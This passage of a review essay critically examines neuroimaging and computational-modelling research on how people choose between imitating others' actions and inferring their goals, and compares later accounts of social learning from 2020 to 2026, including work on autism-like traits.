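| Imitation-only model | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Difference | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Emulation appears to do better with lopsided machines and imitation with even ones, though the learner in this example never changed strategy. The difference falls by 0.09, compared with about 0.10 in the stable blocks of both studies. The example is simpler than the real analysis, in which the researchers fitted each model to people's choices, but it shows that a constant mixture of the two strategies could produce much of this pattern.

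The effect of volatility has a similar explanation. When the goal changes often, the demonstrator's choices push the imitation model's values in different directions, so its predictions weaken and its fit gets worse. The volatility results also depend on a version of the imitation model that learns gradually, and the researchers later abandoned that version.

None of the ten models in the preprint has a constant $\omega$, although fitting one to the same choices was an obvious next step and would not have needed new participants. Gonzalez and Chang count ten models in the published paper as well, so the researchers probably didn't add one during peer review. Without a constant-$\omega$ model for comparison, the behavioural results show that people combined the two strategies, but not that they changed the balance between them from trial to trial.

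### The brain signals that appeared twice

The researchers chose eight brain regions in advance, mostly from Collette and colleagues' 2017 study and the 2014 study of habits and plans. They used the first group to find which regions' activity tracked which quantities, without correcting for the number of regions, and then tested only those pairings in the second group. The table gives t-values for the main results. With 30 people, a t-value above about 1.70 is significant in a one-tailed test.

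| Signal | Region | Study 1 | Study 2 | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation reliability | Right vlPFC | 3.50 | 2.62 | Yes |
| | Left TPJ | 1.72 | 1.96 | Yes |
| | Right TPJ | 2.46 | 0.96 | No |
| Goal update | dmPFC | 2.84 | 2.52 | Yes |
| | preSMA | 3.62 | 3.91 | Yes |
| | Dorsal striatum | 1.99 | 2.15 | Yes |
| Imitation reliability | Medial OFC | 3.67 | Below 1.49 | No |

The goal update signals are the most convincing. Besides the three regions in the table, a whole-brain search in the first study found six clusters, including the anterior insula on both sides and parts of the lower frontal and parietal cortex, and all six replicated. The preSMA region was centred on the spot where the 2017 study had found an update signal, so the area has now responded in three groups of people and two different tasks when observers revised their beliefs. The TPJ carried the update signal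 in 2017 but wasn't among the regions that passed the same test in the first 2020 study.

The evidence for an emulation reliability signal is good in the right vlPFC and weaker in the TPJ. Neither left TPJ result would have been significant in a two-tailed test, although the two together are more persuasive than either alone. The right TPJ effect did not replicate in the second study, but its average was positive there too. These results don't show that the left TPJ matters more than the right.

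The whole-brain search found another reliability signal, in the right anterior insula, which also replicated. Two signals from the participants' own choices replicated too. The medial OFC was more active, and the preSMA less active, the more participants could expect from the machine they picked.

One-tailed tests were reasonable in the second study, because the first had already given a direction to predict. They were more lenient in the first study, where the researchers reported both increases and decreases as significant by the one-tailed standard. A region with no real effect had about a 10% chance of passing the first study and then a 5% chance of passing the second in the same direction, or about a 0.5% chance of passing both. With roughly 50 combinations of region and signal, chance alone would have produced well under one replicated result on average, so most of the replicated signals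 are probably real.

Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the vlPFC, TPJ and anterior cingulate cortex may act as a hub that combines information from imitation and emulation. Charpentier told Caltech that she wanted to look next at how these regions interact. The imaging results are only correlations, but brain stimulation could test whether the regions are necessary. In *Task-dependent and distinct roles of the temporoparietal junction and inferior frontal cortex*, Hogeveen, Obhi and colleagues (2014) had already used weak electrical currents to study how the two areas in the title control imitation, but before anyone had a measure of emulation reliability.

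Charpentier also told Caltech that she would like to know whether the brain chooses between learning from experience and learning from observation in a similar way. A few months later, Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) studied that choice in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*. The question is related, but their study did not test how people choose between imitation and emulation.

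### The signals that disappeared

In the first study, imitation reliability was one of the strongest signals in the chosen regions. When the demonstrator's choices were easy to predict from his past ones, activity rose in the medial OFC and fell in a region of the right inferior parietal cortex. Neither result replicated in the second study, nor did the signal for the difference between the machines' values according to imitation.

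This failure to replicate also counts against the action prediction error, because imitation reliability in the model is that error inverted and rescaled. In the first study, the parietal region that became less active as imitation grew more reliable therefore became more active as the errors grew. Earlier studies had reported action prediction errors in this part of the brain, so the first result had looked like a confirmation.

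If the true effect in the medial OFC were as large as the first study estimated, the second would have had about a 97% chance of detecting it. But first estimates are often too high, especially when researchers follow up only the significant ones. If the true effect were half as large, the chance would have been only about 55%. The failure to replicate therefore makes a strong signal unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. Gonzalez and Chang add that pooling the two samples might have revealed real effects that neither could show reliably on its own.

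A second problem was that the regions that seemed to follow the difference between the two reliabilities were mainly responding to emulation reliability. This difference was supposed to determine how people divide control between emulation and imitation. Four regions seemed to follow it in the first study, and two of them, the dmPFC and the left TPJ, did so again in the second. But a region that compared the strategies should become more active as emulation becomes more reliable and *less* active as imitation does. When the researchers looked at the two reliabilities separately, they found only the increase with emulation reliability.

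Research on individual learning has stronger evidence that the brain compares the reliability of two strategies. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, a study of habits and plans by the same research group, found signals for the reliability of both strategies in the lower lateral prefrontal cortex, as the 2014 study had. Activity there followed the higher of the two reliabilities at the time even more closely. In the token task, only one of the two signals appeared in both imaging studies.

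### Changing the model to fit the brain

Because of these failures, the researchers revised the model to use one-step imitation and a weight that depends only on emulation reliability. Brain data rarely change a model of behaviour in this way. The missing signals alone would be weak support for the revision.

But the revised model also explained people's choices better. Its iBIC was lower by 60 in the first study and 80 in the second. Removing a parameter accounts for only about 16 points of each drop, counting both the parameter's average and its spread across people, so the improvement in fit looks real. Charpentier and colleagues put more weight on the model's accuracy in predicting new people's choices, which they describe as higher in both studies. In their table, though, the two models tie at 76.5% in the first study, and the revised model is ahead by only about one choice in 80 in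 the second.

The researchers also made both changes at once. One-step imitation might fit better while people still keep track of how reliable imitation is, or gradual imitation might work well if only emulation reliability set the weight. The preprint compares neither of these combinations with the revised model. (The caption to its comparison table mentions an eleventh model, but the table and the methods include only ten.)

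The revision also changes what we can conclude from the study. According to the abstract of *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, control shifts towards "the most reliable strategy", but the winning model doesn't calculate the reliability of imitation, so it can't compare the reliability of the two strategies.

With the new model, the researchers searched for a different imitation signal at the moment when participants saw the demonstrator's choice. They looked for brain regions that were more active when he switched from his last machine, although it was still available, than when he chose it again. The preSMA showed this pattern in both groups (t = 2.78 and 2.14). A combined map of the two studies also included the inferior parietal cortex on both sides, the left motor cortex and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

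This signal is distinct from the goal update signal. Suppose an observer is already sure that the demonstrator wants green. The machine with the most green is unavailable, so he takes the second best, and on the next trial he takes the best one. His choice has changed, but the observer expected this, so her beliefs about his goal move by less than 0.01 bits. The two measures were only moderately correlated in the studies (R = 0.35), and the researchers included both in the same analysis, so each had to explain activity that the other could not. The goal update signal also lay further forward in the brain, and the two areas did not overlap on the combined maps. This suggests separate processes but doesn't establish them, because the borders on such maps depend on the statistical threshold.

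The action-change signal is a simple version of the action prediction error. It is large when the demonstrator abandons his last choice, and it doesn't depend on anything before that. So the second study counts against the version of the error that builds up slowly over many observations, but it doesn't rule out action prediction errors in general. In their 2026 review, Morishita and Suzuki still describe imitation as learning from action prediction errors.

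The revised brain analysis also explained the scans better overall. Averaged over the grey matter, the probability that it was the more common of the two analyses in the population was 0.86 in the first study and 0.95 in the second. But it differed from the old one in more than its account of imitation. For example, it took into account whether the demonstrator's last choice was still available, and much of the better fit could have come from this one addition. A large network of regions, including the dmPFC, the preSMA and the anterior insula, was more active when that choice was unavailable, perhaps because people could not simply copy or because those trials were harder in general.

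Checking the revised model in both groups is better than checking it in one, but it isn't another replication, because the researchers had seen both sets of results before they wrote the model. Gonzalez and Chang ask whether a preregistered finding should count for more than a later one that appears in both samples. It probably should, because researchers who can look at two samples can keep trying ideas until one works in both. There is no sign that the researchers tried many ideas here, and one-step imitation is simpler than the model it replaced, which makes overfitting less of a worry. The researchers ask for a further confirmatory study.

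### Copying choices or mirroring movements?

The regions that responded to a change of action overlap with the motor and parietal areas of the mirror system. Charpentier and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that people imitate by observing an action and later repeating it.

Considerable evidence links seeing movements to making them. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* (2026) describes a well-replicated finding that people start a movement faster while watching someone else make a similar one. One prominent explanation, direct matching, is that the features of an observed movement automatically activate the corresponding features of one's own. Something like this could have happened in the token task, because participants watched a video of the demonstrator pressing a button.

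But people can copy choices without seeing any movement, as they did in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. That study leaves open what would happen if the demonstrator's movements were visible. Copying might then become an automatic motor response, or people might still copy because seeing someone choose an option makes it seem more valuable. The token task can't distinguish these possibilities because each machine kept its position throughout a block. Researchers could do so by shuffling the machines' positions between trials or hiding the video.

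It is also unclear whether the signal is related to copying. In *The role of parietal cortex in overimitation*, people watched someone make either straight or needlessly curved movements, then made their own. The researchers measured blood oxygen in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Part of the right inferior parietal cortex was most active when people watched the curved, irrational movements, yet they hardly copied the curvature. The demonstrator's straight and curved movements differed by 0.221 on the study's measure of curvature, while the participants' own movements differed by only 0.014. The researchers warn that their behavioural effects were weak, so this evidence is limited, but it suggests that parietal activity may show that an observer has noticed something odd, not that she will imitate it.

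The same could be true of the token task, where observers may simply pay more attention when the demonstrator stops choosing a machine. A better test would be whether people with a stronger action-change signal imitate more, or whether the signal on one trial predicts copying on the next, but the preprint reports neither analysis.

### Are these just habits and plans again?

Imitation and emulation look a lot like the habits and plans of earlier research, since only emulation and planning use a model of the task. The vlPFC also appears in both literatures. Charpentier and colleagues therefore consider the objection that their distinction is just the older one under new names.

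The researchers reply that habits in the older sense come from rewards, and the observers never learned what the demonstrator's tokens were worth. One-step imitation stores no values and needs only a memory of what the demonstrator did. Planning doesn't normally involve inferring someone's goal from their choices, so machine-learning researchers treat inverse RL as a separate problem. The researchers add that the TPJ doesn't usually appear in studies of planning, and that the motor and parietal areas linked to imitation differ from those linked to habits.

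The reply is convincing for imitation but less so for emulation, which has two steps here. The observer first infers which token is valuable, then uses the mixes on the machines to work out which machine is most likely to give it. The second step is ordinary planning, and it is the only step that the even mixes make harder. So when emulation reliability falls in those blocks, the cause may be less reliable planning, and the vlPFC signal could be the same one that earlier studies found. The researchers partly accept this, since they suggest that the vlPFC may help to choose between strategies of many kinds.

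The TPJ signal is the best evidence for something specifically social, but it is the less secure of the two main reliability signals, and the region also responds to shifts of attention. A comparison without another person would help. In the first few minutes of practice, participants knew which token was valuable, so they had to plan but not infer, but they did this outside the scanner. If the vlPFC also tracked the machines' mixes during that practice and the TPJ did not, we would have a much better idea of which signal reflects which step.

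### Reliable, or merely easy?

Finally, Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that emulation was least reliable in their task when it was also hardest. If people imitated more with the even machines, they may have done so because they judged goal inference untrustworthy or because they wanted to avoid the effort. The researchers argue that theories in which people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits must account for evidence that reliability matters. But this task can't provide that evidence on its own, because both explanations predict the same result.

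Activity in the vlPFC rose when emulation was more reliable, and therefore easier, so it can't simply reflect greater effort on hard trials. It might still have tracked how confident people felt about their next choice, which would also be higher on easy trials. The analysis pooled all eight blocks, so some of the signal could come from differences between blocks with lopsided machines and blocks with even ones, rather than from trial-to-trial changes.

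Some trials in the task could help separate the effect of effort from that of reliability. Sometimes a single choice reveals the demonstrator's goal, and sometimes the observer has to combine two ambiguous choices. Combining them takes more thought but leaves the observer just as certain, and when the machines are the same, emulation is equally reliable in the model. If people imitate more after the ambiguous pairs, effort matters in its own right; otherwise, reliability is the better explanation. The preprint doesn't include this comparison, but it could be made using the choices of all 60 participants.

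## Other explanations of when people copy, 2020 to 2026

In the revised 2020 model, people copy more when the demonstrator's inferred goal doesn't clearly favour one option. But in the token task, observers never saw how well their own choices had turned out, the demonstrator was never wrong, and both players always wanted the same token. Other researchers have changed these conditions, which could affect copying, and some explain copying without any comparison between imitation and emulation.

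### Copying that changes the observer's own values

In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020), Najar, Bonnet and colleagues suggest that watching someone choose an option works like receiving a small reward from it. The observer keeps one value for each option, and her own wins and losses move it in the usual way. When the demonstrator chooses option $d$, its value also moves:

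$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha_i\,(1 - Q(d))$$

In the version that fitted best, the value of the option the demonstrator rejects moves towards −1. Charpentier and colleagues' original imitation model uses the same two updates, but its values reflect only the demonstrator's choices. In Najar and colleagues' model, his choices and the observer's own results update the same value, so he can influence her long after she has stopped watching. They call this value shaping.

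They tested it in two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, who won or lost points by choosing between abstract symbols. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Between their own choices, participants watched another player choose between the same symbols but didn't see his results. They thought he was another volunteer, but a computer generated his choices.

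Value shaping had two main alternatives. In decision biasing, a demonstration makes the observer more likely to choose the same symbol next time without changing how she values the symbols. In model-based imitation, she separately learns how much the demonstrator values each symbol, and this biases her choices. When the demonstrator was skilled, picking the better symbol 80% of the time, value shaping was the best model for an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and nearly all in the second. It also did best overall in data from another study of 302 people, but was the best model for only an estimated 53% of them.

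The order of demonstrations and choices provided a more direct test of decision biasing. Participants saw up to seven demonstrations in a row, and sometimes made several choices before the next one. A demonstration influenced both the first and second choices after it, which decision biasing could not reproduce. Older demonstrations also continued to influence choices after participants had seen newer ones, which the standard version of decision biasing could not reproduce either.

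One-step imitation can explain why a single demonstration has a lasting influence, because the observer keeps copying the demonstrator's latest choice until he makes another. But it can't explain why older demonstrations still influence the observer. If the demonstrator chooses A three times and then B, a one-step imitator copies B. Under value shaping with $\alpha_i = 0.3$, an observer with no results of her own ends up with values of 0.16 for A and −0.16 for B, so she still leans towards A.

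Each account could be right about its own task. Najar and colleagues' skilled demonstrator made a mistake one time in five, so several of his choices together were a better guide than the latest one. In the token task, the demonstrator never made a mistake, but his goal kept changing, so his older choices were often out of date.

Najar and colleagues also suggest that people infer goals mainly when they can learn only from demonstrations. That was the case in the token task, whereas participants in Najar and colleagues' study could also learn from their own wins and losses. Even so, the study's results are only weak evidence against goal emulation. The model-based imitator in their comparison learned which symbol the demonstrator preferred, but there was no further goal to infer that would have helped it choose between new symbols.

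### Consistent but wrong

In the original 2020 model, imitation is reliable when the demonstrator's choices are easy to predict. Experiments by Najar and colleagues show that predictability isn't enough to make people copy. Najar and colleagues had the unskilled demonstrator pick the better symbol 20% of the time, rather than 50%, so that he would be as consistent as the skilled one. If people copied whoever was predictable, they should have copied both equally. But participants learned more from the skilled demonstrator's choices in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.01), and a model with no social learning best explained their choices when they watched the unskilled one.

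Participants couldn't see either demonstrator's results, so they had to judge his skill in some other way. Najar and colleagues propose that they checked his choices against their own values. The imitation rate $\alpha_i$ starts at 0 and changes after each demonstration:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + \alpha_m\,(\tau - \alpha_i)$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 if he chose the option the observer currently thinks is better, and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha_m = 0.2$, three agreements raise the imitation rate to 0.49, and one disagreement then lowers it to 0.39. This model explained choices better than a fixed imitation rate for an estimated 74% of participants in the first experiment and 59% in the second.

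A weakness of the rule is that an observer who starts with the wrong idea will trust a demonstrator who shares it. The rule also doesn't explain everything in the larger dataset, where the demonstrators were real people who chose correctly about 84% or 60% of the time. Each participant watched only one demonstrator. Those who watched the better one imitated more than those who watched the worse one, but only among participants who also knew their demonstrator's score on an intelligence test. Najar and colleagues suggest that the difference in skill may have been too small to notice without the score, but the result also shows that people use information about a demonstrator in addition to evidence from the task.

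In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (Morishita, Murawski and colleagues, 2025), participants chose whom to learn from. In each round, they watched two simulated players choose among three options, with one player choosing much more randomly than the other, and then picked one of the players to learn from in a new game. Most of the 55 people in the main experiment preferred the less random player. With the pilot data included, a player's success predicted this preference more strongly than how predictable the player's choices were (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.39), but the size of the difference is uncertain because the standard errors were about 0.17. Participants who preferred the less random player also tended to imitate more.

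Predictability probably matters too. Morishita and Suzuki describe the 2024 brain-stimulation experiment on the dmPFC as evidence that people rely more on imitation when others' actions are predictable. They also point out that competent people are usually more predictable, so most studies can't show whether observers respond to competence or predictability. Using an unskilled but consistent demonstrator is a good way to separate the two. The token task has no such demonstrator, so it can't show whether people would stop copying someone who was predictably wrong.

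### Copying someone who wants the same things

Copying a skilled demonstrator doesn't help if they want something different from what the observer wants. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people decide whom to copy by inferring what others want. They asked 150 adults to collect coloured gems on a small grid. Each colour was worth a certain number of points, and participants lost one point for every step. Before moving, they watched two simulated players collect gems. The colours had the same values for one player as for the participant, but different values for the other player.

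After everyone had seen what both players liked, the researchers removed some of the information. One group first had to set off without seeing where the gems were, knowing only which way each player had gone, and then had to choose between new gems of unknown value. The other group watched two new players make choices alongside the old ones, and later had to choose between unfamiliar gems with only the new players to guide them. The table shows how many people took a route closer to that of the player who valued the gems as they did.

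| What participants didn't know | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72 | 63 of 72 |
| What the gems were worth | 50 of 72 | 55 of 72 |
| What the gems were worth, with only new players to follow | 52 of 78 | 41 of 78 |

When participants couldn't see the gems, they couldn't work out the best route themselves, so the revised 2020 model would correctly predict that they would copy. But it couldn't predict whom they would copy, because it has only one demonstrator, who always wants what the observer wants. These participants did something between imitation and emulation. They inferred what each player wanted, then used this to choose a player to follow without knowing where that player was going.

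A simpler explanation is that participants followed the player whose choices had earned them points before. This could explain the first two rows of the table, but less easily the last, because participants collected no gems while they were getting to know the new players. To choose between the new players, participants had to notice that one of them made the same choices as the old player who shared the participant's tastes. The evidence that they did this is weaker: it was significant in the first level (p = 0.003) but not in the second (p = 0.41), perhaps because some people wanted to find out what the other gem was worth. Only 16 of 78 participants mentioned matching new players to old ones when they explained their choices.

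Observers may also have to work out who is doing well when they can't see anyone's rewards, a problem that Hawkins and colleagues studied in 2023. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that learning from others improves performance in complex environments. If people can make such inferences, an observer might imitate someone because she has inferred that he is doing well, so imitation doesn't necessarily mean that inference has failed.

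### Advice against experience

Diaconescu and colleagues studied how people weigh advice against what they have seen for themselves. In their experiment, 48 volunteers predicted whether the next card would be blue or green. They could rely on how often each colour had recently come up, or on a video of an advisor who knew more than they did but sometimes had a reason to mislead them. They then bet between one and ten points on their prediction. The odds of each colour and the accuracy of the advice changed independently, quickly at some times and slowly at others.

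Their model weighs the two sources by precision, which is the inverse of uncertainty. Leaving out a parameter for people's general tendency to trust the advisor, the weight on advice is

$$w_{\text{advice}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{advice}}}{\pi_{\text{advice}} + \pi_{\text{cards}}}$$

If the advice prediction has a precision of 3 and the card prediction has a precision of 1, the advice gets 75% of the weight. Doubling both precisions doesn't change this. The best version of the model also tracked how quickly each source was changing. It had an estimated frequency of 63% among participants, compared with 15% for the next best model, which also weighed both sources but ignored these changes. No model that used only one source was above 6%. As the model predicts, people followed a source less when it was changing quickly, especially if it was the advice.

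Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the midbrain increased as the weight shifted towards personal experience. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, increased as it shifted towards advice. These regions differ from the vlPFC and left TPJ, where activity followed emulation reliability in the token task. Diaconescu and colleagues used the size of the bets to check whether their signals merely reflected confidence, and found that they did not. The token task had no such measure, so its vlPFC signal might still merely reflect confidence.

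The two studies are compatible because they examine different decisions. In the card game, people decided how much to trust another person compared with their own experience. In the token task, they had no useful experience of their own and had to decide how to use the demonstrator's choices. Someone could weigh advice by its precision and still have a fixed habit of copying, or the reverse. In 2024, Charpentier and colleagues went on to study how people choose between learning from observation and learning from their own rewards.

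The card game does provide an example of evidence for a real comparison. Its model includes both sources, unlike the revised 2020 model, and the researchers varied the two sources independently.

### Learning which cues pay off

People might also learn from experience when copying is worthwhile. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that other people's choices are just another feature of an option, like its colour. The observer adds up the features of each option, each multiplied by a weight:

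$$Q(a) = \sum_j w_j\,x_j(a)$$

Here $x_j(a)$ might be the share of other people who chose option $a$, or how much they earned from it. After she receives a reward $R$, the same prediction error changes all the weights:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,(R - Q(a))\,x_j(a)$$

If popular options keep turning out well for a learner, the weight she gives to popularity rises, and she will follow the majority even among options she has never seen. If they keep disappointing her, the weight can become negative, and she will follow the minority. Schultner and colleagues say that this resolves conflicts between social learning strategies without a separate mechanism to choose between them, because the cue that has best predicted rewards has the most influence.

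Their first experiment tested this with 285 people, who made 50 choices between two colours. One colour won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants also saw what 100 other players had supposedly chosen. One group saw about 80% of these players choose the better colour, and the other group saw about 80% choose the worse one. Everyone then chose between two new colours that won equally often. On the first of these choices, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second group.

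This is hard to explain by how predictable other people are, since the majority was equally consistent in both groups. It also counts against the usual form of value shaping, in which another person's choice can only make an option more attractive. An observer who completely distrusted the other players would have chosen at random, but most people in the second group went against the majority. Najar and colleagues had also found a hint of people going against others' choices. In their second experiment, value shaping best explained choices made alongside the unskilled demonstrator once they allowed the imitation rate to be negative.

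Other experiments produced similar results when participants saw other players' winnings instead of their choices, and when they had four options. When participants saw both choices and winnings but only one had predicted rewards, they followed that one. What they learned also carried over to a different task, in which they estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing somebody else's. On a scale of how far they moved towards the other estimate, the median was 0.36 for people who had learned that the majority was right and 0.27 for those who had learned that it was wrong (p = 0.004). This difference is much smaller than in the first experiment, so participants probably learned less about other people in general than about the game.

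The last experiment tested whether social and ordinary cues share one learning process. If they do, people should learn less about each cue when both predict the same reward. The 309 participants learned about one pair of colours on its own and another pair while seeing what others chose. They then chose between equally rewarding colours from the two pairs, without seeing anyone else's choices. As predicted, they tended to prefer the good colour they had learned about without seeing others' choices. Between the bad colours, they slightly preferred the one they had learned about while seeing others' choices (p = 0.035). But people who can follow the majority have less reason to pay attention to the colours, which could produce the same pattern even if the two kinds of learning were separate.

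Schultner and colleagues' model fitted best in all six experiments (1,941 people in total), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also fitted simulated choices from rival models well, according to the supplement to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*. When it fitted a set of simulated choices best, the probability that it had produced them was only about 0.5, compared with 0.34 for a random guess among three models. The 92% and 30% in the first experiment are better evidence, because they don't depend on fitting a model.

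### Could fixed weights explain the token task?

In the token task, observers didn't find out whether their own choices had earned anything, so during the main task they couldn't have learned when copying worked. They could still have used weights learned elsewhere, and they might have seemed to switch strategies even if those weights never changed.

Take the earlier example in which the demonstrator wants green, machine A is unavailable, and the observer has to choose between B and C. C gives green more often, but the demonstrator has chosen only B of the two. Suppose she adds up the evidence, with a fixed weight of 10 on the difference in the chance of green and a fixed weight of 1.25 on what he chose:

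$$P(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10\,\Delta - 1.25)}}$$

With lopsided machines the difference $\Delta$ is 0.15, so she chooses C 56% of the time. With even machines it is 0.10, and she chooses C 44% of the time. She goes from mostly emulating to mostly imitating, although neither weight has changed. Schultner and colleagues similarly explain that people copy more when they are unsure because other cues have more influence when the options seem equally good.

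None of the ten models in the 2020 preprint adds up the two kinds of evidence like this. Such a model could replace the arbitration weight, but the observer would still have to infer that the demonstrator wants green. Schultner and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this kind of inference, and suggest combining the model with inverse RL. So their account challenges the idea that the brain has an arbitrator more than it challenges the idea that people infer goals.

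### Does copying save effort?

Effort is the other main alternative explanation, since goal inference in the token task was least reliable when it was hardest. Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, propose that people can copy someone's actions, infer how much that person values each option, or infer that person's goals and beliefs, and can convert one kind of knowledge into another. Vélez, Wu and Cushman, in *Representational exchange in social learning*, describe a trade-off between the effort a computation takes and the flexibility of what it produces.

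The newcomer at the restaurant could also do something between copying his colleague's orders and working out that she wants seafood. He could learn that she prefers the platter to the pie and the pie to the steak, which would let him choose between any of those dishes but wouldn't help him with the new soup. Once he has decided that she has good taste in seafood, he may copy whatever she orders from then on. His later choices would look like plain imitation but rest on an earlier inference.

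Keßler and colleagues used simulations to show that people might also come to share someone's values by copying their actions, without inferring anything. Their simulated learners searched a 10-by-10 grid for rewards, alongside an expert for 10 rounds, then alone for another 10. Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others gave a higher value to the moves they saw the expert make. Neither kind tried to work out what the expert wanted or knew, but copying took them to useful places, where they learned from their own rewards. In most cases, their values ended up closer to the expert's than the values of learners who had searched alone.

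Learners that followed the expert and also built a map of the grid kept improving after the expert left, and eventually did best of all. Those that followed without building a map did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. The simulations show that an observer can seem to know what a demonstrator values without having inferred it, though they don't show that people learn this way. Observers in the token task couldn't have done so, because they had no rewards of their own to learn from.

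Keeping track of other people also takes effort. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, treat how much information to store about each person as a decision that depends on how useful the information will be. An observer might save effort by remembering what type of person someone is, as participants in the gem experiment may have done with the new players.

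If people weigh effort against benefits, they should imitate more when the machines in the token task are even, just as the 2020 model predicts. In the example with B and C, choosing the better machine is worth 1.5 cents on average when the mixes are lopsided but only 1 cent when they are even. The accounts make different predictions about other changes to the task:

| Change to the token task | Reliability | Effort against benefits | Learned cues |
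|---|---|---|---|
| The valuable token is worth ten times as much | No change | More emulation | Little change at first |
| Observers have to remember a long number while they choose | No change, if they are still sure of the goal | More imitation | No change, if they are still sure of the goal |
| Observers first practise with feedback in a version where copying earns more | No change | No change, if effort and benefits are now the same as before | More imitation |

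None of these tests would be perfect. Higher stakes could make people choose more carefully whichever strategy they use, and having to remember a number could make them less sure of the goal. People might also learn during practice how much effort goal inference is worth, as Held and colleagues' participants seem to have done with planning. But higher stakes would at least separate the effect of effort from that of reliability, because they make goal inference more worthwhile without making it more accurate. In 2025, Levy and colleagues set out to test directly whether people weigh the effort of emulation against its benefits.

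## Large samples and differences between people, 2024 to 2026

Levy and colleagues reported no evidence that people weigh the effort of emulation against its benefits. Some people may instead nearly always infer goals, while others nearly always copy. Psychologists have mostly treated such differences as noise around a true value, according to *A computational cognitive neuroscience approach for characterizing individual differences in autism*, the introduction to a journal's special issue. The 2020 imaging studies had 30 people each, too few to show how common each strategy is. Researchers have since tested hundreds of people at a time on similar tasks online.

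### Sorting observers by strategy

Wu, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation*, gave the token task to 943 adults and then to another 352. Dolan (2024), in *Autistic traits linked to specific pattern of social learning, study finds*, reports that the researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do short tasks for pay. The researchers fitted five models to each person's choices. One used only imitation, one used only emulation, one combined the two with a constant weight, and one was a dynamic arbitration model. The 2020 preprint lacked a comparison with the constant-weight model. The fifth model described people who weren't learning from the demonstrator. Wu told Dolan that some participants had fixed habits, such as always choosing red or repeating their own previous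 choice.

The researchers grouped people using five numbers for each person. Three measured how well the imitation, emulation and non-learning models explained the person's choices. The fourth measured how much the constant mixture improved on the better of the two single strategies, and the fifth measured how much dynamic arbitration improved on the constant mixture. An algorithm then grouped people whose numbers were in similar proportions, regardless of their overall size. For example, if imitation and emulation have fits of 0.40 and 0.10 for one person and 0.20 and 0.05 for another, the algorithm treats the two people as identical on those numbers, although the second person's choices are much noisier.

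A simpler method is to assign each person to the model that scores best after a penalty for extra parameters. When Wu and colleagues compared the two methods, one of their groups disappeared under the simpler one and its members were split between two others, so a person's group depends partly on the method.

*Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), Wu's web page about the project, describes the four resulting groups as non-learning, imitation, emulation and mixture. One of the five numbers measured the advantage of dynamic arbitration over a constant mixture, but the clustering produced only one mixture group. It therefore did not separate people who keep adjusting the balance between imitation and emulation from people who always use the same balance.

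### A weak link with autism-like traits

The study mainly aimed to test whether people with more autism-like traits, which vary across the whole population, infer goals less. Participants filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-item questionnaire. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds sets of items that people tend to answer alike, to separate autism-like traits from other things the questionnaire measures.

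They estimated emulation bias, the standing tendency $\delta$ of the 2020 model, by fitting the dynamic arbitration model to each person's choices. People with more autism-like traits had a lower bias, with a correlation of −0.124 in the larger sample (p < 0.001, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.19 to −0.06). Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2022) had reported a correlation of −0.152 in 901 people on the same task, in the conference abstract *Computational Characterization of Social Inference Deficits Associated With Autism Traits*.

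These correlations are small. A correlation of −0.124 means traits account for about 1.5% of the differences in emulation. In a random pair of participants, the one with more autism-like traits would have the lower emulation score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if traits and emulation were unrelated.

Wu and colleagues report that the findings replicated in the second sample. This adds some support, because a true correlation of −0.124 would have had only about a 64% chance of reaching significance with 352 people. The association also held when they controlled for the model's other parameters, including how randomly people chose and how much they relied on simple habits. It was specific to autism-like traits, with no sign of a link to social anxiety (p = 0.945).

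Traits were unrelated to how much people adjusted the balance between strategies. The researchers measured this adjustment by a person's propensity to arbitrate and by the weight the person gave to uncertainty, which the 2020 equation had no parameter for. Both measures had correlations with traits between −0.01 and −0.03 in both samples. With 943 people, the confidence intervals exclude correlations as strong as −0.124, though noisy estimates could hide a real link.

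Autism-like traits were lowest in the emulation group, as the bias result would suggest. But they were highest in the non-learning group. If people with more of these traits had simply shifted from emulation to imitation, the imitation group should have had the highest scores.

A low emulation bias can be misleading here because the model assigns to imitation whatever control emulation loses, and even someone who does neither gets a value of $\delta$. Wu and colleagues found that autistic traits were associated with less emulation but were unrelated to imitation. The evidence suggests that people with these traits emulate slightly less and don't copy more to make up for it. This is better supported than the claim, at the start of Dolan's article, that they tend to favour imitation.

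### One's own rewards or someone else's choices

In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024), Charpentier, Wu and colleagues studied a different choice, between learning from one's own rewards and learning from another person. They ran their task online with 126 people and then with 493.

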